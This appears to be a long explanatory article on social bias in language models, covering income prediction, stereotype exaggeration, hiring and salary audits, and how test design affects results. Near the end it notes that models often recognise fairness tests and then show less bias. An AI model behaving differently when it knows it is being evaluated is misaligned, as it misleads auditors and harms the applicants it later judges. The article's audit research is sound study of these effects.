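SPD = |P(predicted high | woman) − P(predicted high | man)|

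The equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison, but only among people who really are high earners:

EOD = |P(predicted high | woman, high earner) − P(predicted high | man, high earner)|

Suppose 30 of 100 men and 13 of 100 women earn more than $50,000. A program that predicts every income correctly has a parity difference of 17 percentage points and an equal opportunity difference of zero. Reducing the parity difference to zero would require at least 17 wrong predictions. A parity difference is therefore a sign of exaggeration only if it is larger than the real gap.

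### How GPT-3.5 enlarged the income gap

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo ten details from each Adult record, with no solved examples, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. The model predicted a high income for 6.5% of women and 46.4% of men, a parity difference of 39.9 points. Among people who did earn more than $50,000, it correctly identified 35.7% of the women and 84.0% of the men, an equal opportunity difference of 48.3 points.

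The real gap follows from these numbers and the model's accuracy. Let p be the true share of high earners in a group, s the share the model predicted, t the share of high earners it recognised and a its accuracy. The correct answers are the high earners it recognised, pt, plus the low earners it did not mistake for high ones, (1 − p) − (s − pt). This gives a = 2pt + 1 − p − s, and so:

p = (a + s − 1) / (2t − 1)

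GPT-3.5 was right about 89.8% of women and 74.2% of men, so p is about 0.129 for women and 0.303 for men. The table applies these figures to 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

| Per 1,000 people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Earned more than $50,000 | 129 | 303 |
| Predicted to earn more than $50,000 | 65 | 464 |
| High earners recognised | 46 | 255 |
| High earners missed | 83 | 48 |
| Low earners mistaken for high earners | 19 | 209 |

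GPT-3.5 predicted a gap more than twice as large as the real one, which was about 17 points. It predicted half the actual number of high-earning women and one and a half times the actual number of high-earning men. Its accuracy was still higher for women, because so few of them had high incomes.

When Liu and colleagues removed sex from the profile, the parity difference fell to 28.7 points. The fall alone shows only that GPT-3.5 used the information, as an accurate predictor might, though they take it as further evidence of bias. The stronger evidence is that the reduced gap was still well above the real one. Removing the line for sex doesn't hide it, because the profile also gives the person's role in the family, such as husband or wife.

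Further training on the Adult records reduced the parity difference to 19.0 points, close to the real gap, and the equal opportunity difference to 7.1. The exaggeration therefore came mainly from the model's earlier training, not from the census data.

A small gap can also accompany poor predictions. When the researchers included 50 examples with reversed answers in the prompt, the equal opportunity difference fell to 3.7 points, but accuracy dropped to 68% for women and 61% for men. On a German credit dataset, GPT-3.5 rated about 98% of each sex as good risks, which left almost no gap, but it was right about half the time.

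### The gap in newer models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, repeated the test on Adult with later models. They averaged the results over three random splits, each holding out a fifth of the records for testing. The last row of the table gives the average for four conventional methods (logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and a neural network) trained on the remaining records without fairness correction. They again gave the language models no solved examples.

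| Model | Accuracy | Parity difference (sex) | Equal opportunity difference (sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76.8% | 26.2 points | 17.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 26.2 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4% | 25.0 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 29.0 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0% | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Conventional methods | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |

In the full dataset about 11% of women were high earners, and the share of men was probably close to the 30% in the 2023 sample, which would make the real gap about 19 points. The conventional methods roughly reproduced this gap, but all five language models exaggerated it. GPT-5 was 6.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o mini but had the same parity difference, and it was worse at recognising high-earning women relative to men. The pattern for race was similar, with a parity difference of 21.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 9.8 for the conventional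 methods. All five models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

Part of such a gap can come from the yes-or-no format. If 60% of men and 40% of women with a certain profile are high earners, the most accurate guesses are yes for every man and no for every woman, which turns a real gap of 20 points into a predicted gap of 100. The format can't fully explain the gap on Adult, because the conventional methods also had to answer yes or no. Some models' risk scores on ACSIncome were also off by different amounts for different racial groups before anyone applied a cut-off.

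Li and colleagues also found that some earlier studies had reported fairer results because they used test samples in which men and women were equally likely to be high earners. GPT-4o mini's parity difference was 14.3 points on a sample of that kind, compared with 25.8 on a random sample. The real gap in the balanced sample was zero, so the model still predicted a difference that didn't exist.

### Why a generalisation might overshoot

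Psychologists have an explanation for exaggerated stereotypes in people. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge a group by its representative traits, meaning those that are much more common in the group than elsewhere. For a trait a, a group G and a comparison group C:

representativeness = P(a | G) / P(a | C)

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives red hair as an example of an exaggerated generalisation. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, more than five times the worldwide share of less than 2%. Red hair therefore comes to mind when people think of the Irish, and they overestimate how common it is among them.

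In the 2023 Adult sample, men were about 2.3 times as likely as women to have a high income (0.303 / 0.129), while women were only 1.25 times as likely as men to have a low income (0.871 / 0.697). A model that judges by representativeness should therefore overestimate the share of men with high incomes more than the share of women with low incomes. GPT-3.5 overestimated the first by 16 points and the second by 6. But a general tendency to answer "yes" would also have raised its error for men and lowered it for women, so this is only suggestive evidence that it judged by representativeness.

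An equation from economists who study stereotypes measures the size of the exaggeration:

believed average of G = true average of G + γ × (true average of G − true average of C)

A belief about groups is accurate when γ is zero and exaggerates a real difference between them (a "kernel of truth") when γ is positive. For GPT-3.5's income predictions, γ is about 0.9 for men and 0.4 for women.

Jeoung and colleagues calculated γ for American political parties. In a long-running election survey, Democrats and Republicans stated their own positions on ten issues, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents also said where they thought each party stood, and six language models answered the same question. The average γ was 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. If Republicans really averaged 5 on an issue and Democrats 4, a γ of 0.44 would mean an estimate of 5.44 for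 Republicans, and 0.89 would mean 5.89. The lowest model average, 0.59 for Llama 3 8B, was still above the human average, though the values varied a lot between issues.

This comparison is fairer than most because people and models answered the same question in the same format. It is stronger evidence that models exaggerate differences between the parties than that representativeness is the cause. A separate score measured how far a party's most representative answers pulled the model's estimate. For GPT-4, this score was strongly positive for Democrats (3.37) but slightly negative for Republicans (−0.08). On a questionnaire about moral values, Llama 3 8B understated the difference between the parties.

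### Simulated people who resemble their group too closely

Some companies ask language models to answer surveys in place of real people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, four models received a person's demographic details and predicted that person's answers to ten questions from a US survey or 16 from a survey of 63 countries. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the answers group membership explained:

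η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

A value of 0 means that the group reveals nothing about a person's answer, and 1 means that it determines the answer completely.

Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the real figure was about 1.5% and the models' figure reached 67%. The models exaggerated group differences to some degree for nearly every combination of question and group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when prompted to give a probability for each answer.

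Some of this has an innocent explanation. The prompt asked how one specific person would answer, and the group's typical answer is a reasonable guess. Suppose two equally large groups average 3 and 5 on a scale, and the variance within each group is 3. The variance between the groups is 1, so η², the between-group share of the total variance, is 0.25. If a model gives every member the group's average answer, η² rises to 1, although both averages are correct.

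A model with accurate information about the groups would at least rank them correctly, but Sonnet picked the wrong group as the one with the highest share of people at the top of the scale in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Chance accounts for some of these mistakes, because there were only about 100 simulated people per question. If a firm asks whether a 58-year-old applicant would be willing to learn new software, a stereotyped "no" harms the applicant whether the model has misjudged the age group or merely given everyone in it the group's typical answer.

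Some of the differences between groups had almost no basis in fact. Sonnet's answers on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for everyone differed by 74 points between education levels, while real people's answers differed by less than 5.

### A hiring game with four equal groups

To test whether a model can invent a difference between groups, researchers need groups that its training text contains no stereotypes about. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which the player advises the mayor of a fictional city on hiring. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four made-up groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks an applicant, learns immediately whether the hire succeeded, and tries to get as many successes as possible.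 Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

The jobs belong to four classes, according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Examples are doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. To measure how strongly a player sorted the groups into classes, the researchers used entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

H = −sum over job classes of p × log₂(p)

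stratification index = 2 − average H over the four groups

Here p is the share of a group's hires that went to one class. A group spread evenly over the four classes has an H of 2 and adds nothing to the index. The index would be 1 if every group split its jobs evenly between two classes, and 2 if every group worked in only one. Random hiring scored 0.25 instead of 0, because a group gets only about ten jobs in a game, and so few jobs rarely fall evenly across the four classes.

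People scored 0.84, while the newest models in each family averaged 1.39 over 30 games per model and prompt type. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered directly, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 1.83. The lowest score among these models was 0.89, for Qwen 2.5 72B when it reasoned before answering. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku, whose score was at or below the level of random hiring.

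Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had already proposed how people form false stereotypes about equal groups. A player who succeeds with a Tufa doctor tends to hire Tufa doctors again and learns little about the other groups. If the first Reku doctor fails, the player may never hire another and so never discover that the failure was bad luck. When a player hires one worker from each of the four groups for the same job, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

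*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) suggests that stronger models are more prone to forming new stereotypes because they draw more precise inferences from earlier outcomes. A weak model that ignores those outcomes can't draw false conclusions from them.

However, repeating what worked did not make the models any worse at the goal in their instructions, since any way of choosing among the applicants produces 40 × 0.9 = 36 successes on average. It harms the groups that never get certain jobs. This also explains why changing the goal helped. Of the remedies that Wu and colleagues tried, explicitly asking the model to aim for diversity worked best, while a higher temperature made no significant difference in three of four models.

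Lowering the chance of success to 10% gave players a reason to try other groups. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but only 0.31 when it reasoned first.

It is less clear whether the models formed anything like a stereotype. After the original game, people rated some groups as more competent or caring than others. The index for models records only who got which job, and simply repeating successful choices could produce the same pattern. The groups usually ended up in different jobs from one game to the next, which suggests that most models weren't reacting to the made-up names. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, because when it answered directly, its pattern varied less between games than any other model's. The names or the order of the applicants may therefore have contributed to its high score.

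This problem can't arise in software that judges each application separately and never learns how its choices turned out. The game is closer to hiring by an AI agent that keeps a record of past hires, though such an agent would know much more about each applicant than a group name. Giving the models more information about the applicants reduced the sorting, but not reliably.

### When one group simply has more reports

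A model can also favour one of two equal groups because it was given more text about that group. Psychologists call it illusory correlation when people see a link between two things that the evidence doesn't support. In the classic experiments, people associated rare bad behaviour with the smaller of two groups, although both groups behaved equally well.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) adapted this test. Nine models and 100 people read 39 statements about members of two animal communities. The statements described 18 good acts and 8 bad ones in the larger community, and 9 good and 4 bad in the smaller, so 69% of the acts were good in both. Each participant then chose a teammate from one of the communities. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, which is not significantly different from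 half. The models chose it 15% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 chose it 12% of the time.

A similar choice between two companies gave weaker results. People picked the company with fewer reports 40% of the time and the models 31%. GPT-5.2 was close to even at 43%, and Gemma 2 9B preferred the smaller company.

Mai and colleagues treat an even split as correct, but there is a case for choosing the larger community, because more evidence makes a good record more trustworthy. A standard adjustment adds one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act to each record. The larger community then scores 19/28, or 67.9%, and the smaller 10/15, or 66.7%. If a model must name one community, this small advantage is enough to justify choosing the larger one every time.

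A control test partly answers this objection. In it, the larger community had 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, a slightly worse record than the smaller community's. With the same adjustment, the larger community scores 65.4% and the smaller 66.7%, so the models should choose the smaller. GPT-5.2 did so only 31% of the time and GPT-4o 22%. Someone who started out more sceptical could still defend choosing the larger community, because the shorter record would do less to overcome that scepticism. When both communities had 13 statements and equally good records, GPT-5.2 chose the formerly smaller one 41% of the time, so most of its original preference came from the number of statements.

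The researchers also looked for a cause inside three small open models. They identified the internal signals that changed most when they added a reminder not to infer unsupported links. Altering those signals directly, without the reminder, raised how often the model chose the smaller community from 17% to 35% in Llama 8B and from 11% to 32% in Gemma 2 9B. In all three models, signals linked to good acts were more than twice as strong in total as those linked to bad acts. This fits the idea that the models respond to how much good they have read about a group rather than to the proportion of good to bad.

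The same thing could happen in hiring if a firm gave a model its past appraisals. Suppose 26 appraisals are of graduates from one university and 13 are of graduates from another, with the same proportion of good appraisals in each group. The model might prefer new applicants from the first university only because the firm had hired more people from there.

### Two clerks who differ only in sex

Exaggerated and invented differences are factual errors, so both accuracy and fairness are reasons to avoid them. An accurate generalisation is harder to judge. Suppose a male clerk and a female clerk have the same age, schooling, working hours and marital status, and 55% of men and 40% of women with this profile earn more than $50,000.

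Assuming equal numbers of each sex, a model that uses sex should predict a high income for the man and not for the woman, and it will be right about 57.5% of such clerks. A model that ignores sex treats them as one group, in which 47.5% are high earners, so it should answer "no" for both and will be right 52.5% of the time. Using sex makes the model more accurate, but it also gives different answers to two people with the same record.

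The best defence of accuracy is that a person's income is a fact. If employers pay women less for the same work, a model that ignores sex will overestimate women's incomes and hide the discrimination. An agency that used the model to find people with low incomes would then overlook some women who need help.

The best argument for equal treatment is that the woman has the same record as the man and no control over what other women earn. The lower average may itself result from unfair decisions by employers. If a new employer uses it to offer her less, her lower pay will enter the next survey and make the generalisation look even better supported. The case for equal treatment holds even if the generalisation is true of women on average. Of every 100 women with her profile, 40 are high earners, and a model that predicts "no" for all 100 misses all 40, while identifying every high-earning man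 with the same profile.

The conflict between accuracy and equal treatment would matter less if ignoring sex barely reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues tested FairMask, which alters the information about sex before a conventional program makes its prediction. Accuracy on Adult stayed at 84.9%, but the parity difference fell only from 18.1 to 17.6 points. Other details may still have revealed much of the same information, so the result is weak evidence that a program can treat the sexes equally without losing accuracy.

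A model could treat male and female clerks with the same profile identically and still have a large parity difference between the groups, because men and women in the data also differ in their jobs and hours. Forcing that difference to zero could require the model to favour a woman over a man with the same profile, which would also be unequal treatment.

The choice of norm should depend on what someone will do with the answer. A researcher estimating incomes should use sex if it improves the estimate. An employer choosing between the two clerks should not, because past income partly reflects other employers' decisions and is a poor measure of how well either clerk would do the job. The case is harder if the groups differ in something the employer legitimately cares about, such as how long people stay. Equal treatment may then leave the employer worse off, but the employer can often reduce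 this disadvantage by learning more about the individuals. Once both clerks have completed a work sample, for example, their sex should add little to a prediction of how well they will do the work.

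## Names and other identity cues in hiring decisions

An employer who wants to treat equally qualified men and women alike still has to check whether its screening software does. The standard test is a correspondence audit, in which researchers submit matched applications that differ only in an identity cue, such as the name. Social scientists developed it to study human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 applications. Distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

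The method also works on language models, and costs much less, because researchers can give a model the same résumé under any number of names. Some audits found that models favour women, others found that they favour men, and a large one from November 2026 found both, depending on the job.

### Scores and callbacks

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. The model gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores. Comparing only women with men, or only Black with White applicants, would not have shown that the penalty fell on Black men in particular.

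Other models favoured men. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements and asked for each whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman. Most tended to choose the man, especially for better-paid jobs. The three models in Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. These were embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They don't answer questions about whom to hire, so their results may differ from a chatbot's.

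*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the widest comparison so far, covering 29 models and 177 occupations. The models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates, with effects about as large as that of six months to a year of extra education. In experiments with human employers, the employers discriminated against Black candidates, and the advantage for women was about a third as large as in the models.

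Base models showed only small effects. Further training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty two and a half times as large. This fits the earlier evidence that tuning brings out biases, although the larger advantages may still be modest. The result doesn't explain why Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models favoured men, because the two studies used different models, jobs and questions.

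### Choosing between two CVs

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on pairs of CVs for the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each model chose between the two CVs, then chose again with the names swapped. The test covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each. Every model favoured women, and overall the CV with the woman's name was chosen in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions. Larger models and reasoning models were no less biased than the rest. The models included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the results describe models from early 2025 and before.

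The exchange of names makes it possible to work out how often the name must have decided the matter. If a model picks the same CV both times, the woman wins once and the man wins once. Let x be the share of pairs in which the woman wins both times and y the share in which the man does. Then:

share of choices won by women = (1 + x − y) / 2

A share of 56.9% means x − y is 13.8 percentage points. So in at least 13.8% of pairs, or about one in seven, the model chose whichever CV had the woman's name.

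Being listed first helped even more than having a woman's name. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models favored the first candidate overall. Adding pronouns to a name also helped both men and women slightly.

When the same models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average score was higher by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This is compatible with the forced-choice result, because if two CVs both deserve an 8, adding 0.05 for a woman's name hardly changes the average score but can decide every forced choice between them. Rozado deliberately used CVs of similar quality, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would choose a woman over a clearly stronger man.

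Rozado extended the test in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. It covers 20 models and 24 kinds of decision. Half are favourable to the person chosen, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and half are unfavourable, such as a layoff or an eviction. Women were chosen in 56.4% of the favourable decisions and 48.7% of the unfavourable ones. This helps to rule out the possibility that models simply tend to answer with the woman's name, since they would then have chosen women more often than men in the unfavourable decisions too.

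Ethnicity made much less difference in that report. When the documents stated it, models chose White candidates less often for favourable outcomes, but the effect was extremely small, and it disappeared when names were the only cue to ethnicity. Similarly, the Indian surname test in *Can AI Judge You?* found no significant average effect.

### An average near zero

*Automating inequality?*, a study from Bocconi University in Milan published in *PNAS* in November 2026, tested the newest models in any of these audits. They were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek 3.2, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian news report by Antipov (2026). The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random, and then evaluated the applicants and recommended salaries.

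Averaged over all occupations, men and women scored almost the same. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about as much where women hold more than 80%. In a simulated first screening for the most male-dominated occupations, a woman's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's.

A small difference in scores can cause a much larger difference in pass rates because many applicants score close to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 80 and 30 of 100 men pass, five of them with scores of 80 or 81. If the model takes two points (2.5% of 80) off each woman's score, only 25 of 100 women with the same résumés will pass.

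Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, said in *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (SMC España, 2026) that such cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It probably explains part of the disagreement. Rozado's models were also more likely to choose women in professions with more women (correlation 0.48). According to Rozado, *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2023), an early audit in which ChatGPT rated 34,560 combinations of vacancies and CVs, found gender bias in jobs unusual for the applicant's gender.

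But the mix of jobs can't be the whole explanation, because the models Rozado tested preferred women in all 70 professions, though the preference was not statistically significant for carpenters. Across these studies, models tend to match applicants to jobs usually held by their gender, but their overall preference for one gender varies with the model and the task.

Recommended salaries followed a different pattern from scores. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with wide pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. According to Carrasco Farré, this is far below the real pay gap. So if the recommendations are forecasts of what employers will pay, they don't exaggerate the difference between groups. But the models still recommend different salaries for people with comparable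 records, which is the same conflict between accuracy and equal treatment as in the case of the two clerks.

The way the prompt revealed gender also mattered. When a name replaced the explicit statement, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with wide pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 recommended more for them. An employer who tests a model by typing "female" into the prompt may therefore misjudge how it treats a CV that indicates gender only through a name such as "Emily".

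### Is it the name or the wording?

A résumé includes a description of the applicant as well as a name, and writers tend to describe women as warm and men as forceful. The Bocconi team found this in the résumés their models wrote, which more often described women as friendly and ready to help colleagues. If a model then scores a woman lower, the cause may be her gender, the description or both.

Keita and colleagues separated the two. They started with 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection, covering 24 occupational fields, and turned each into twelve applications, a man's and a woman's for each of six groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American). Work history, education and skills were identical in all twelve. What differed was:

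- the name and title, such as Mrs. Emily Walker or Mr. Ryan Allen
- the pronouns
- a clause about affiliations and sometimes a language, which signalled the group and was the same for its men and women
- stereotyped wording, consisting of an adjective ("empathetic" or "decisive", for example), a leadership phrase ("people manager" or "technical lead") and a sentence about colleagues

Five models estimated an annual salary for every version: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, a large DeepSeek model and small Llama and Mistral models. Each played two roles, an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and a senior HR expert trained in fairness. The study dates from November 2026, and all five models were well behind the strongest ones at the time.

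In all ten combinations of model and role, the male version's average salary was higher, by $756 to $2,715 (0.98% to 2.82%). The gap appeared in each of the six groups and remained under 48 ways of analysing the data. But all six groups used the same stereotyped wording, so they don't confirm the gap independently.

For a random 300 of the résumés, in White and Black versions, the researchers then crossed the cues. They gave Mr. Allen the wording written for women and Mrs. Walker the wording written for men. That makes four salaries, which can be written S(name, wording) with m for male and f for female:

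name effect = ½ × [S(m, m) − S(f, m) + S(m, f) − S(f, f)]

wording effect = ½ × [S(m, m) − S(m, f) + S(f, m) − S(f, f)]

The "name" here includes the title and pronouns. The two effects add up to S(m, m) − S(f, f), the original gap between the male and female versions. Suppose a model estimates $84,000 for the fully male version, $83,000 for the man with female wording, $82,500 for the woman with male wording and $81,000 for the fully female version. The name effect is then $1,750 and the wording effect $1,250, which add up to the $3,000 gap.

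The table shows the real results as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions. GPT-3.5 is missing because OpenAI had retired it. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Recruiter: name | Recruiter: wording | Recruiter: total | HR expert: name | HR expert: wording | HR expert: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41* | 1.03 | 0.62 | −0.19* | 1.49 | 1.29 |
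| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 | 0.45* | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 | 0.47* | 2.85 | 3.32 |

Male wording raised the salary estimate in all eight cases, but a male name reliably did so in only four. In those four, the name accounted for between 32% and 59% of the gap, though these shares are rough because there were only 300 résumés. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of estimating a higher salary for a male name. It gave lower estimates for anyone described as an empathetic people manager, which the total gap alone would have made look like lower estimates for women.

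Whether the wording effect counts as a gender bias is debatable. Some of the phrases could describe different work, and an employer may have good reason to pay a technical lead more than a people manager. Keita and colleagues checked the pairs in which both versions happened to use "business leader". The gap stayed positive in all ten combinations of model and role and was statistically clear in six, but the two versions still differed in the adjective and the sentence about colleagues.

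The experiment also sorts the wording perfectly, so that every man gets the male phrases and every woman the female ones. Real applicants overlap. If a share M of men's résumés and a share F of women's use the male wording, and the two effects simply add up, the expected gap is:

gap = name effect + (M − F) × wording effect

With male wording in 60% of men's résumés and 40% of women's, the gap between men and women for Llama as a recruiter comes to 1.33 + 0.2 × 2.34, or about 1.8%, half of what the experiment found. So the 0.98% to 2.82% in the main results is better read as the gap between a stereotypical man and a stereotypical woman than as the gap between men and women in general.

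The same models showed different patterns in their other outputs. In short written recommendations, they described the female versions with more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness, but this difference came almost entirely from the résumé's wording, and part of it was the models repeating the résumé's adjectives. Only one of 16 tests found a significant effect of the name on such words, and that effect went against the stereotype. When the models suggested suitable jobs, they put slightly more managerial titles at the top of the list for the male versions.

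Differences between ethnic groups varied far more from model to model. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant in GPT-3.5 and none in Llama. When the researchers asked four models to identify an applicant's group, the models were right for only 8% of the White versions and 48% of the Native American ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Those two groups also received the lowest salaries on average, so a model may have been responding to how clearly an application signalled a minority background.

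### What removing the name leaves behind

Deleting names works well against bias when the name is the only identity cue. Rozado's CVs had no other signs of gender. When "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names, and men and women had each label equally often, every model chose the two genders equally often. This balancing was needed because models chose "Candidate A" 52.3% of the time. In the think-tank experiments, by contrast, deleting the line for gender but leaving the names reduced women's share of favourable choices only from 56.4% to 54.1%.

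Most real résumés contain identity cues besides names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested the cues that remain after an employer removes the names. They wrote 100 neutral résumés, each for a different real job advertisement in Singapore, and then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. For example, a Chinese applicant might speak Mandarin and Hokkien, and a Malay applicant might volunteer at a mosque. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, or 4,000 in addition to the neutral ones.

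The models could identify applicants' ethnicity and gender, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Applicants' languages were almost enough on their own to identify ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 for ethnicity with all the details present and 0.130 after languages were removed in addition to other details. Always naming the same one of four equally large groups would score 0.1. Hobbies and activities revealed gender.

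Tan and colleagues then had 18 models judge the résumés in two ways. In the first, the model compared a marked résumé with the neutral one for the same job, shown in both orders, and either chose one or declared a tie. In the second, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The models favoured the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Differences between ethnic groups were larger than differences between men and women of the same group.

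Comparisons with the neutral résumé are hard to interpret because it lacked the whole section, and a model may rate any applicant higher for giving more information. Comparisons between the groups avoid this problem. The researchers also deliberately chose stereotyped details, which means many real résumés will reveal less. A model that rewards chess or a robotics club may not associate them with a gender, but the same applicants lose out whether it does or not.

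An employer could also delete languages and hobbies, but a second language is useful in many jobs. Wording is harder to remove because it runs through the whole document. After the Bocconi team removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a simple program still guessed the résumés' intended gender correctly 81% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Bot Mutiny notes in *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) that this figure applies to résumés the models wrote, not those of real applicants. It also doesn't prove that a screening model uses the same clues. But Keita and colleagues' crossed résumés show that such wording can change a salary estimate regardless of the name at the top.

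Removing too much information from an application can also harm the applicant. Wang and colleagues found that missing information about qualifications hurt marginalised groups more than others, and disabled candidates most of all. If an employer removes awards and memberships but the rest of the application still reveals a disability, the applicant loses evidence that would have helped while remaining exposed to bias.

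Removing names is still worth doing because it is easy and removes any effect the name itself has. Rozado recommends also checking how each group fares, which requires the employer to keep a record of applicants' gender and ethnicity that the model can't access.

### The audits compared

The sizes in the table measure different things, so a larger number in one row doesn't mean a stronger bias than in another.

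| Study | Task | Cue | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kline and colleagues (human employers) | Contact an applicant | Name | Distinctively Black names 2.1 points lower |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank résumés by similarity to a job | First name | Female names favoured in 11.1% of cases |
| An and colleagues | Score a résumé | Name | Women higher, Black men lower |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Call back a man or a woman | Gender | Most models favour men, more so in better-paid jobs |
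| Wang and colleagues | Hiring decisions in 177 occupations | Gender, race, disability | Women and Black candidates favoured, disabled ones penalised; worth 6 to 12 months of education |
| Rozado, CV pairs | Choose one of two | First name | Women win 56.9% |
| Rozado, think-tank report | Choose one of two for a good or bad outcome | Name and stated gender | Women get 56.4% of good outcomes, 48.7% of bad ones |
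| Tan and colleagues | Choose or score without names | Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | Details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men favoured |
| *Automating inequality?*, as reported by Antipov | Score applicants and recommend pay | Stated gender, wording | Women's scores 2.7% lower in the most male jobs, higher by a similar amount in the most female; pay 1.6% lower |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Name, pronouns, wording | Male versions 0.98% to 2.82% higher |

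## Whether an audit measures the model or the test

Audits that vary applicants' names differ on which groups models favour, possibly because many of the reported biases come from the tests. A model's results can change when it is asked to rank applicants instead of rate them. Models often recognise a fairness test and may then show less bias than usual. If two applications differ only in the name, a model is likely to judge them equal, which hides any preference. And if one group's names happen to be put on weaker applications, the difference in quality looks like discrimination.

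### A bias that changed direction

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) showed how much an audit's format can matter. Fourteen models read appeals for charitable help with medical bills, rent or education, in which a name signalled the claimant's race and gender. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 places below White claimants, or about one place lower in every 15 lists. Hispanic claimants also ranked lower, but not significantly, and there was no effect for Black claimants. So only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a disadvantage. Both of their effects are tiny, but the same models produced the ratings and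 the rankings, so differences between models can't explain the reversal.

When a list repeated one appeal under names of different races, the typical model always divided the money equally. Lukk also used disguised lists, in which the appeals differed. On those, the typical model divided the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise may be due to chance, because the average ignores the direction of each gap. Random differences therefore raise the average instead of cancelling out, and a model that divides everything equally produces none.

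The reason for a claimant's need mattered far more than race. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it.

### The same comparison in hiring, lending and medicine

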